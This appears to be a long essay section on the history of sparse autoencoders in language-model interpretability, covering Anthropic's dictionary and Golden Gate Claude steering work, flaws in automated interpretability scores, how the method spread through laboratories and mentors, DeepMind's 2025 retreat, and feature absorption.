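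Researchers find the tokens a latent promotes by multiplying its decoder column by the weights that turn activations into scores for the next token. This worked well for Bricken's team because their model had only one layer. In a deeper model, later layers can change the latent's effect.

Readers of the page for the Arabic-script latent would be right to conclude that it has to do with Arabic script. Both the top examples and the tokens it promotes are in Arabic script. When the team set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting a full stop.

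The dashboard mostly shows texts on which the latent fires, so it can't easily show what the latent misses. This latent doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", but a different one does. The team noticed this because they had written a separate test for Arabic script and compared the latent with it.

### Theme, prediction and use

People use dashboards to support three claims about a latent: its top examples share a theme, its description predicts which new texts will activate it, and the model uses the concept to produce its output. People can easily move from one claim to another because a single page seems to support all three.

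A latent's top examples can share a theme that poorly predicts what activates it weakly. Nearly all the tokens that strongly activate the Arabic latent are Arabic (98% at the top of its range), but only 25% of those that barely activate it are, so someone who took any activation to mean Arabic would usually be wrong about the weak ones. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons also seem to have one meaning until a reader checks the weaker examples.

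Good predictions also don't show that the model uses the concept. As a control, the team shuffled the numbers within each of their model's weight matrices, which destroyed whatever the model had learned, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "nature" or "span". The description "fires on the word 'nature'" would predict such a latent almost perfectly, but the shuffled network has learned nothing about nature. The same token always enters the network as the same numbers, which leaves a consistent trace in the activations that the sparse autoencoder finds.

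### Anthropic's 2023 ratings

The Arabic latent was a chosen example. To find out what a typical latent was like, Bricken's team had one of the paper's authors, Adam Jermyn, rate random latents and neurons without being told which were which. He saw excerpts from the whole range of strengths, formed a hypothesis about what the unit meant, and gave points for:

- his confidence in the hypothesis (0–3)
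- how well the most strongly activating tokens fitted it (0–5)
- how well the promoted tokens fitted it (0–3)
- whether any promoted tokens that didn't fit had clearly weaker effects (0–1)
- how specific the hypothesis was (0–3)

The maximum score is 14 rather than 15 because a unit with full marks for its promoted tokens has no misfits and so cannot earn the extra point. Jermyn scored 412 bands of activation strength from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis. The median band for latents scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

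The difference is large, and sampling weak activations made the test harder than most. But the only rater belonged to the team that built the method, and may have found it easy to recognise a page about one narrow subject as a latent's. The team also left out 460 of the 4,096 latents because they fired never or almost never. Most of the points are for a shared theme, and at most four are for the latent's effect on the output.

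For a larger sample, the team had Claude write and test descriptions of latents and neurons, much as Cunningham and colleagues had done with OpenAI's models. This time, the test excerpts came from the whole range of activation strengths. Latents scored well above neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to predict which tokens a latent or neuron would promote, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

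### Golden Gate Claude

The 2023 model had one layer, so nobody knew whether the method would work on a model that people used. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) answered this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* using Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained three sparse autoencoders on its middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In the largest, 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

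One latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The team asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate how well about 1,000 excerpts that activated the latent fitted its description. The excerpts that activated it most strongly fitted very well, while those that activated it more weakly included other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The team also found that 100 random latents had clearly higher automated scores than 100 random neurons.

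Other latents were more abstract. One fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. When the researchers forced it to a high value on correct code, the model made up an error message.

To steer the model, the researchers replaced the activation x at every token with

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the latent's ordinary value, dᵢ is its decoder column and v is the chosen value. The formula keeps the reconstruction error, so it changes only this latent's contribution. For the bridge latent, v was ten times the highest value seen in the autoencoder's training data. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Values around a hundred times the maximum typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

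Anthropic released the public version on 23 May 2024, two days after the paper, and kept it online for 24 hours. Anyone using Anthropic's website could talk to it by clicking a bridge logo. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and when asked for a love story it would write about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The company stressed that it had not retrained the model or given it a hidden instruction to play a bridge.

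People could enjoy the Golden Gate demonstration without knowing what a sparse autoencoder was. In a short blog post, *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) called it "absurdly fun and weird" and reported that the model's first suggested name for a pet pelican was "Golden Gate". The same week, Axios told general readers in *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) that programs like ChatGPT might one day be much easier to understand and control.

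Pushing along the latent's direction changed the output as expected from its label. This showed that the direction affects what the model writes and doesn't just track the text it reads, which top examples can't show. In its announcement of the paper, Anthropic went further, saying such experiments indicated that the features are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world.

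That goes too far, because a direction can detect a concept and steer the model towards it without being part of how the model normally works. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 when the text mentions a bridge and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on all real text, but raising it makes later layers produce sentences about bridges. The direction (1, 1) then passes both tests. Its dot product with the activation is 1 on texts about bridges and 0 on others, and adding it makes the model talk about bridges. Yet this direction plays no part in how the model processes real text. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar case from a 2024 paper led by Makelov, in which an edit changed a model's answer through a previously unused route. The same doubt applies to the Golden Gate experiment, since it set the latent far above any value observed in the training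 data.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* has better evidence that the model uses its latents, though it is much less entertaining than the Golden Gate demonstration. The team gave Claude the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it correctly completes with "Sacramento". They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany fell. The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are sensible steps towards the answer. Setting an active latent to zero is also a much smaller change than setting it to ten times its maximum.

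The same experiment shows that a latent's activity can be a poor guide to how much it matters. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on that sentence, and the California latent the 97th. Across this example and one other, the correlation between how active a latent was and how much removing it mattered was only 0.12. Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

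### Automated scores on untrained networks

Nobody can read 12 million dashboards, so researchers came to rely on automated interpretation scores. The first warning about these scores was in an appendix to the 2023 paper. Latents from the shuffled network had a higher median score than latents from the trained one, because single-token latents are easy to describe. When single-token latents were excluded, the trained network's latents scored higher, and the shuffled network's scored about as badly as neurons. Jermyn also rated the trained network's latents higher, partly because his rubric gave points for promoted tokens, and the shuffled network's promoted tokens made no sense.

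Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a later version of the January 2025 paper on randomly initialised transformers. They compared trained Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several untrained versions of each. One version had random weights with the same mean and variance as the originals, another kept only the trained tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, and a third was the model before training. They also included a control that received fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated token gave a different input each time.

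For each version, they trained TopK autoencoders on 100 million tokens, with 64 times as many latents as the activation has entries and 32 latents active at a time. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, write a description of each one. The same model then did a task called fuzzing, in which it was given excerpts with some tokens marked and judged whether those tokens had activated the latent. The score is the chance that it ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

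On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and untrained versions had overlapping scores at most layers, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. On the smallest models, the untrained versions scored lower. Heap and colleagues say that Anthropic's 2023 scores had separated random from trained networks, but this is true of only some of those scores, since the appendix reports the opposite for the median activation score.

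The latents differed in a way the scores did not measure. In the untrained networks, latents at every layer typically fired on only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual metrics are useful but insufficient, and that researchers should routinely compare their results with those from a random network.

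In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga offers one reply, that the result discredits the scoring and not the dictionaries. They think automated interpretation is still poor but will improve as language models write more specific descriptions. Sparse autoencoders did not help agarriga's own research, but agarriga still thinks the method could work well.

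This reply is partly right, since human ratings and promoted tokens did distinguish the networks. But "fires on the word 'nature'" is already a correct description, and a perfect scorer would give it full marks even though it doesn't show that a network has learned to use the concept. And if automated scores are too poor to count against the dictionaries, much of the evidence that Sonnet's latents were better than its neurons doesn't count either, because it came from this kind of score.

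### How much the scores depend on the procedure

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (July 2026) examined whether the scores were stable. They scored about 250 latents per experiment in four ways, using Pythia-160M and a larger open model, Apertus-8B. Simulation predicts a latent's value on each token, as in Cunningham and colleagues' work, and detection picks out the excerpts that activate it. Fuzzing works as in the previous study, and purity measures whether strong activations occur only on the described concept.

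They then varied the collection of texts, the random draw of excerpts, the model that wrote the description and the wording of the description. For every score on both models, these choices together accounted for more of the variance than the design of the autoencoder did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the choice of texts accounted for 50%.

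The table gives the share of variance that comes from stable differences between latents. A value near 1 means the latents keep their relative scores when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 or below means they don't. Each cell lists Pythia-160M first, then Apertus-8B.

| Score | New random excerpts | Reworded description |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.82, 0.93 |
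| Fuzzing | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Purity | −0.01, −0.08 | 0.65, 0.85 |

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses scores to pick latents. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best latents on one draw of excerpts overlapped with the ten best on another draw about as much as two random lists of ten would, which is fewer than one shared latent on average when there are 250 to choose from.

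Averages over many latents were much steadier, with mean detection scores on Pythia-160M between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Heap and colleagues compared averages, so this instability weakens their result less than it weakens claims about particular latents. However, they relied on fuzzing, which van der Ben and colleagues advise against using alone. Some of the variation between collections of text may also be real, because a latent for program code rarely activates on Wikipedia text. The study tested whether the scores are consistent, which is necessary but not sufficient for them to measure interpretability.

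### Whether the demonstration drove adoption

Potts thinks Golden Gate Claude led the entire field to commit fully to sparse autoencoders. He calls the reaction irrational because Anthropic had not compared the method with strong alternatives such as prompting the model. The demonstration made that comparison easy to overlook, since a chatbot that responds as if it were the bridge can look like proof that researchers have found the model's internal representation of the bridge. The paper was more careful and stated that it did not show any of the features to be useful for safety, but people who only tried the chatbot would not have seen this.

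The timing counts against the strong form of this account. *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out of months of work on scaling the method, and it already described "a flurry of work" by others following the 2023 papers. The blogger agarriga dates researchers' excitement to 2023 and especially 2024. Google DeepMind's team had also made scaling a main goal by April 2024, before anyone outside Anthropic had used Golden Gate Claude. These researchers were already interested, having read the earlier papers and browsed the dashboards.

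Potts's account is more plausible for people who arrived later. Many of the junior researchers he describes probably learned of the method through the demonstration or from colleagues who had seen it. But OpenAI's scaling paper and DeepMind's free autoencoders appeared within three months of the demonstration, so a rise in activity that summer can't be attributed to it alone.

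## Endorsement by laboratories and mentors

In 2024, so few people worked on mechanistic interpretability that a handful of teams and mentors could set its direction. Anthropic had backed sparse autoencoders since 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and a training programme in Berkeley steered many newcomers towards the method. This backing may have given outsiders real information about the method, or people may have copied one another. These explanations are hard to tell apart while everyone agrees, but DeepMind's change of mind in March 2025 provides a way to test them.

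### A field of about 50 jobs

In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on its own interpretability team. The team had hired ten people during 2023 and planned to keep growing. Not everyone on it trained autoencoders, since it also had groups working on attention and circuits. Even so, anyone who wanted a job in the field had a good reason to learn a method used by what was probably its largest employer.

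That same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a progress update, inspired by Anthropic's "excellent monthly updates". The team's two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. OpenAI published its scaling paper in June.

The laboratories' endorsements were less independent than they looked. Nanda had worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah before he led the DeepMind team. Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the September 2023 paper, had joined Anthropic by April 2024 and co-wrote the recommendations of other groups' research in its update.

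Cunningham's 2023 paper came out of MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. In summer 2024, its ten-week research phase had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors. Several papers from that cohort were about sparse autoencoders, including one that introduced BatchTopK, with Nanda as last author, and one on judging autoencoders by how briefly they describe activations, with Lee Sharkey as last author. Other scholars worked on jailbreaks, backdoors and tests of AI agents, so particular mentors were promoting the method rather than the programme as a whole.

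Many of these people posted their work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for AI safety research, where readers vote on posts and debate them in the comments. A mentor, a future employer and whoever wrote the latest important paper might all read the same post. Newcomers got fast feedback this way, but mostly from people already interested in the method.

### Nanda's students

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who blogs as agarriga, thinks Nanda's charisma and the many eager young people he was mentoring did a lot to spread the method. Garriga-Alonso had some view of this as senior author of a paper from the same MATS cohort, on a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, but he says he did not follow the excitement at its height.

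Mentors could plausibly have helped sparse autoencoders spread through interpretability research, because one mentor can train many newcomers. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had supervised around 50 people, as many as the full-time jobs in the field that Anthropic had counted a year earlier. He said he takes on about eight scholars every six months. At that rate, he would have taken on about 24 in the 18 months between the 2023 papers and DeepMind's change of course. He also said that, with weekly meetings, people new to the field can often have a paper at a top conference in three or four months. Many of these scholars go on to share code, write posts and advise others.

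Not all of Nanda's students studied sparse autoencoders. One of their best-known projects found a single direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, and it didn't use an autoencoder. Applicants to MATS also choose their mentor, so some who worked on sparse autoencoders with Nanda probably already wanted to. His mentoring can't explain the start of the boom, because Sharkey supervised Cunningham's project and Anthropic ran its own.

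Nanda's public role may have mattered as much as his teaching. When the interviewer asked how to keep up with the field, he said he usually hears about papers through Twitter and tries to post about any interpretability paper he thinks is good. He guesses that 95% of readers never get past the first post in a thread. He said perhaps one in three of the papers shared there is worth attention, and that people who can spot the nonsense don't share it. A newcomer who follows the field this way mostly learns which papers respected people like.

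In an interview, Nanda used the term "founder effects" to explain why the field favoured very detailed reverse engineering over simpler methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a trait is common in a population because its few founders happened to have it, whether or not it helps. When the field began, many people doubted that studying a model's internals would reveal anything, and the small groups who disagreed hoped to understand networks completely. Their successors inherited that ambition. Nanda did not apply the term to sparse autoencoders by name, but elsewhere in the interview he included their directions among the components that the field had fixated on.

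The field's growth fits this idea. Anthropic counted about 50 jobs in the field in April 2024, and Nanda estimated a couple of hundred people in mid-2025. The two figures are not directly comparable because one includes students, but many of those people must have arrived while sparse autoencoders were the default. That would explain why Potts met junior researchers who could not imagine another approach.

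### How copying can go wrong

In a simple economic model called an information cascade, sensible people copy one another into a mistake. Suppose a new method is equally likely to be good or bad, and researchers decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each runs a private trial that gives the right answer two times in three, and each can see what earlier researchers chose but not how their trials went.

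Ana goes first and follows her trial. Ben goes next. If his trial agrees with Ana's choice, he does the same as her. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin. The chances for the pair are:

| What Ana and Ben do | If the method is good | If the method is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 5/9 | 2/9 |
| They differ | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Both reject | 2/9 | 5/9 |

If the method is bad, Ana adopts it with probability 1/3. Once she has, Ben adopts it if his trial is also wrong (1/3), or if his trial is right but the coin toss leads him to adopt anyway (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3). His chance is therefore 2/3, and the chance that both adopt it is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9.

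Carla sees that Ana and Ben have both adopted the method, but her own trial went badly. Two adoptions are 2.5 times as likely with a good method as with a bad one, and a bad trial is half as likely. Together these give odds of 5 to 4 that the method is good, so she adopts it despite her own result. She would also have adopted it after a good trial, so Dev, the next researcher, learns nothing about the method from her choice. He is in the same position as Carla, and so is everyone after him.

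A bad method therefore starts a run of adoption in 2 of 9 cases after two people have chosen. If Ana and Ben choose differently, their choices cancel out and the process starts again, so a bad method eventually takes over in 2 of 7 cases, or about 29%. If 25 researchers had pooled their trials and followed the majority result, they would have been wrong about 4% of the time. Everyone in the run behaves reasonably, but no one else learns the results of the later trials.

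### Where the model fits

The copying explanation fits newcomers best. A student in 2024 could see that three large companies were spending heavily on sparse autoencoders, but could not see all of the private judgement behind those decisions. A student whose own autoencoder was useless could easily blame the training, because beginners' runs often did go wrong. Garriga-Alonso still believes in the method although it did not help his own research, but he had reasons other than copying to discount that experience. He argues for the method from the theory and from other people's published results, and his networks were small enough to analyse by hand.

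The model fits the laboratories poorly, because they published their evidence. Anthropic's April 2024 update gave its loss formula, training settings and scores for nine training runs on small models. DeepMind's update included replications and negative results. If Carla had published her bad trial, Dev would have seen two adoptions and one bad result, putting the odds at 5 to 4 in favour. A bad trial of his own would then have lowered them to 5 to 8, and he would have rejected the method instead of copying the earlier adopters. Publishing wouldn't stop Carla from adopting the method, but it would let later researchers correct the mistake.

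Forum readers were also willing to upvote criticism. In September 2024, the post announcing the paper on feature absorption, a fault in what autoencoders learn, got 74 points and 19 comments on LessWrong. The summary of DeepMind's April update got 73 points and no comments. Leask and Karvonen, whose papers did much to expose the method's problems, did some of their work on it as MATS scholars, under mentors who had helped spread the method.

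Another problem for the model is that adopting a method brings more benefits when others use it too. A student who chose sparse autoencoders in 2024 got free weights, working code, a mentor who knew the subject and readers who would comment. The student benefited from these even while privately doubting that the latents were the language model's features. People can converge on a method for these benefits without anyone holding a false belief, which fits the evidence that many users never believed the strong claims.

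### What the laboratories knew

For their endorsement to carry real information, the laboratories had to know something that outsiders didn't, and in one respect they did. Only Anthropic could have tested the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, and it was far from certain to work on a model that size. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a DeepMind post from December 2025, lists the fact that nothing broke at that scale among the "basic hurdles" the method had cleared.

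The same post, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, undermines the idea that DeepMind's backing was informative. The team recalls adopting the method because it might make any activation readable, and says it learned little either way about that possibility in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Those six months ended in April 2024, when the team announced that both its main goals concerned sparse autoencoders. An outsider who took the announcement as a sign that DeepMind had checked the method and found it sound would have been wrong.

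The team blames its choice of measurements. It had been improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but did not know what a smaller error meant or how small it needed to be. In hindsight, it thinks it made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster by testing the method on tasks. This explanation followed a disappointment, so it may be too neat. But if it is right, the published results did not address the question people cared about, and researchers could all have found the same evidence encouraging and made the same mistake without copying one another.

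### Outside critics and insiders

Potts observes that most negative evaluations of sparse autoencoders had little effect until influential insiders began to say similar things, and that attitudes then changed shockingly fast. He is not neutral, since he helped build a benchmark that was one of those evaluations.

Potts connects the problem to an argument by Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic that a field still working out its goals needs room to explore, without benchmarks or fixed ideas of what counts as a result. He has some sympathy with this, having started out in linguistics, which works in much the same way. But he points out that a benchmark gives an unfamiliar idea a way to win attention. Without one, popular groups get a hearing whatever they do, while everyone else has to justify every assumption. He admits to some "sour grapes" about this.

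The December 2025 post confirms part of his case, that the arguments were available earlier. It thanks Potts, Stephen Casper, Buck Shlegeris and several others for making many of its points before the team did. It is less clear whether people ignored those arguments, because Smith and colleagues attributed their March 2025 decision to "parallel work" as well as their own experiment. Some of the earlier criticism also came from insiders. Nanda and Rajamanoharan of DeepMind co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, February 2025), which found that simpler methods could match the autoencoders' apparent successes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they "really wanted SAEs to win", and that early gains kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

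It can be reasonable to give more weight to bad news from people who hoped for good news. As an invented example, suppose a rival would report failure 90% of the time if the method were bad and 60% of the time if it were good, while an enthusiast would report failure 60% of the time if it were bad and 10% of the time if it were good. The rival's report shifts the odds against the method by a factor of only 1.5, and the enthusiast's by a factor of 6. After watching Ana and Ben, Carla starts from odds of 5 to 2 in favour. The rival's report lowers them to 5 to 3, so without a trial of her own she still adopts the method. The enthusiast's report lowers them to 5 to 12, and even a successful trial of her own would not quite bring them back to even.

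Such a run can also end abruptly after one credible report because, even if hundreds of people have joined, it still rests on the evidence of the first two. A negative report from DeepMind's team was particularly hard to dismiss. Defenders could blame an outsider's failure on badly trained autoencoders, but DeepMind had trained the best-known open ones.

An experimental result from a large team evidently influenced researchers more than a theoretical objection from one of the method's founders. Sharkey co-wrote the 2022 Conjecture report that started this line of work, but his group later gave up on sparse autoencoders for theoretical reasons and began decomposing a model's weights instead. Garriga-Alonso counts the group's departure among the doubts that built up before March 2025, but dates the turning point to DeepMind's announcement.

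### After March 2025

The announcement covered only *fundamental* research on sparse autoencoders, and only "for the moment". Garriga-Alonso's summary is that the team was disappointed and was stopping work on them. He says people now tell him sparse autoencoders don't work and imply that he should study something else, which he calls an overcorrection. Potts, who had opposed the boom, thinks the retreat was irrational too. He compares it to deciding that carpentry is useless after learning that a jigsaw is good only for cutting curves.

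One experiment on detecting harmful requests was not enough to show that sparse autoencoders don't work. If people concluded this because a respected team had stepped back from the method, then imitation contributed to its decline as well as its spread. The evidence for this is anecdotal, though, and some researchers may have been following Anthropic to a newer tool. In the same month, Anthropic put forward transcoders, a related method that imitates what a component of the model computes instead of reconstructing a single activation.

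Critics of mechanistic interpretability as a whole also used DeepMind's announcement. *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum post, quotes an article by Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who has long been sceptical of the field and favours studying a model's overall representations. Hendrycks had his own arguments, for instance that the model's operations may not rest on neat human concepts at all, but he also cited DeepMind's disappointment with the method's results and its decision to deprioritise the work.

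### The December 2025 post

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went much further than the March announcement. In it, the DeepMind team gave up its aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and called on others to join it in a more practical approach. The team advised researchers to pick a goal that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that tracks progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first, developing a new technique only when methods such as prompting and probes have failed.

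The team still recommended sparse autoencoders for discovery, but with less investment than the method had received. It also noticed that it and others had a strong bias towards fancy, intellectually satisfying techniques. This bias would have contributed to the boom even without any endorsement.

This was also an endorsement, and it spread through the same channels. The day after the post came out, Nanda presented its argument in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Within about two weeks, the annual *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* listed "pragmatic interpretability" as a separate research agenda. The label spread quickly, but the listing doesn't show how many people changed what they were doing. Potts says the post pushed sparse autoencoders into further decline and, to his regret, made people he knows more sceptical of interpretability as a whole. He thinks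 four years was far too short a trial for a goal that might take 40 or 400.

This time, a dissenting reply called *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared on the forum four days later and drew 168 points. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher objected that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin to explain in advance what their theories would be good for. The post had partly conceded this by saying that some of the field should continue open-ended work, but it argued that such work was already over-represented because researchers enjoy it.

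Another commenter, evidently Hendrycks, blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah for the long dominance of an approach whose failure he considered foreseeable. Deference may well have played a part, but much of the early evidence against strong claims came from Olah's own group. Anthropic published the result with shuffled weights, and its April 2024 update included an essay by Tom Henighan comparing superposition with caloric, the imaginary fluid that scientists once used to explain heat. Henighan thought that experiments might well disprove the superposition hypothesis but that it could still be useful in the meantime, so readers who took Anthropic's backing as a guarantee were more confident in the theory than some of the company's own researchers.

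## Whether the features were faithful to the model

Researchers can copy one another and still settle on a method that works. They mainly hoped that the latents of sparse autoencoders would match the concepts a language model computes with, and they could test parts of this idea from the start. Some of the evidence against it was public while the method was spreading, and some came only after researchers had retreated from the method.

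### Four separate outcomes

In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four outcomes that researchers often run together:

| Outcome | What a researcher claims | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | The dictionary contains the directions that produced the data | A comparison with known directions, which exist only for artificial data |
| Semantic interpretability | A latent's description is right | Correct predictions on new texts, including near misses |
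| Mechanistic faithfulness | The unmodified model computes with this variable | Controlled edits, and tests for other routes to the same output |
| Behavioural utility | The method does a stated task well | A comparison with simpler methods on that task |

A latent can pass one of these tests and fail another, as the invented bridge direction did.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a real case in one of DeepMind's free dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 fires on words that begin with S. It detects them with an F1 score of 0.81, and someone reading its top examples would label it correctly. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell that word and a linear probe can read the first letter from the activation.

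On "short", the first-letter information comes from latent 1085, which fires on variants of that word. Its decoder column has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When the team set latents to zero while the model was naming the first letter of "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. That effect disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder column.

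The label "starts with S" therefore describes latent 6510 fairly well, but it is a poor account of where the model keeps this information. Anyone who used the latent to check whether the model represented the first letter of "short" would get the wrong answer.

### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic's researchers were fairly open about how much their dictionaries missed. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity in their small model with their main dictionary's reconstruction of it. The model scored 79% on the usual scale, where 0% is its performance with that activity deleted and 100% is its original performance.

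In a January 2024 note, Anthropic's team doubted that it had found "true features" and said there was no clear evidence that it had "found all of them". The team thought this less surprising given feature splitting. If latents keep splitting as dictionaries grow, there may be no dictionary size at which the list of features is complete.

That May, Templeton and colleagues reported that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They expected that finding a full set of features would take far more computation than training the model had.

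A careful reader in 2024 knew that the dictionaries were incomplete. That is a milder fault than being wrong, because an incomplete dictionary can still be accurate about the concepts it contains.

### Running GPT-4 on the reconstruction

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues used training compute as a more meaningful measure of what a dictionary misses. When they replaced the activations of a single layer, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, with a dictionary's reconstruction of them, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

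Prediction improves slowly as training compute grows, so a tenfold cut in compute reduces accuracy moderately and doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its ability. That is still a large drop from changing one layer, and the figure doesn't show which abilities suffered. The autoencoder's score of 98.2% on the usual scale hides this drop. If, hypothetically, deletion raised the loss by 10, an autoencoder with that score would still raise it by 0.18, which is a lot for a strong language model.

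Larger dictionaries reduced the error but may not be able to eliminate it. The team's formula for how error falls with dictionary size fitted much better when it included a constant amount of error that would remain at any size. They suggested that this remaining error might come from other kinds of structure in the activations, or from noise. They also acknowledged that many of the random activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic", though they hoped better techniques and greater scale would fix this.

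A further experiment on GPT-2 Small tested faithfulness and interpretability together. The team described each latent as a set of short word patterns, used the patterns to predict the latent's values, and ran the model on those predictions instead of the real values. At best, the model did better than one that predicts each token from only the previous token. The descriptions therefore missed most of what the reconstruction captured, partly because word patterns can't express abstract concepts.

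### Keeping the error

Researchers who trace a computation through a model, known as circuit analysis, have a partial answer to reconstruction error. They add it back, as Anthropic did in the Golden Gate experiment. If e is the error and a researcher changes the latents' values from f to f′, the edited activation is

x′ = Df′ + b + e = x + D(f′ − f)

With no edit, x′ equals x and the model runs exactly as before, so any change in the output comes from the edit, not from the imperfect reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues ran their experiments on "short" this way. Sparse feature circuits, a method Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2024, include the error at each point as a node in the diagram, alongside the latents.

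Adding the error back lets researchers study the real model instead of a damaged copy, but the error is still an unlabelled list of numbers. If an important step runs through an error node, the researcher learns that something happened there but not what it was. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the edited activation may be unlike any that the model produces on real text. Researchers may also miss a latent that the model normally uses, because removing it can have no visible effect if the model has a second route to the same answer.

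Others have tried to establish when the reconstruction is good enough. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive an upper limit on the original model's average loss on new text from measurements of the model running on the reconstruction. They count the limit as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is a very weak standard. GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B all met it. In Llama, later layers met it more easily, partly because errors there grew less on the way to the output. The method deals only with the model's predictions, so a dictionary could pass even if its latents divided concepts up arbitrarily.

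### Absorption

The gap in the "starts with S" latent has the same cause as the one in the "elephant" example that Nanda gave 80,000 Hours, and it isn't an accident of one training run. A simple calculation shows why training tends to produce such gaps. Suppose a model represents "starts with E" as the direction (1, 0) and "elephant" as (0, 1), each with strength 1. Its activation is then (1, 0) on "echo" and (1, 1) on "elephant". The natural dictionary has a latent for each concept, and both fire on "elephant".

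But the elephant latent can carry both facts. Its decoder column becomes (1, 1)/√2, and the other latent switches off on that word:

| Word | Natural dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| "echo" | E latent = 1 | E latent = 1 |
| "elephant" | E latent = 1, elephant latent = 1 | Elephant latent = 1.41 |
| Sum of values on "elephant" | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but the absorbing one has a smaller penalty. An ordinary encoder can easily produce the absorbing dictionary's activations. If the E latent's row is (1, −1), its score is 1 on "echo" and 0 on "elephant". The E latent has more exceptions in a larger dictionary.

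Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss when one concept always implies another. They also showed it in a toy example with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When feature 1 fired only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, while the other two latents were unaffected. The toy data met every assumption of the theory of superposition, including that features are sparse and represented as directions, so those assumptions are not enough to ensure that an autoencoder learns the right features.

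The team then tested hundreds of autoencoders on real models, using the task of identifying a word's first letter because the right answers are easy to check. They found absorption in every autoencoder, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. No latent did as well as the linear probe. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main latent does not fire at all and one other latent clearly takes its place. Karvonen and colleagues later observed partial absorption, in which the main latent still fires weakly.

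Nanda's other example is closer to how people might use a dictionary. A large dictionary may have separate latents for Einstein, Feynman and other scientists. Each can absorb "male scientist", which may leave no latent for the general concept. A researcher checking whether the model represents Einstein as male would then find only the "Einstein" latent. Chanin and colleagues worry that a latent for bias or deception could have the same gap, and that the missed cases could be the ones that matter.

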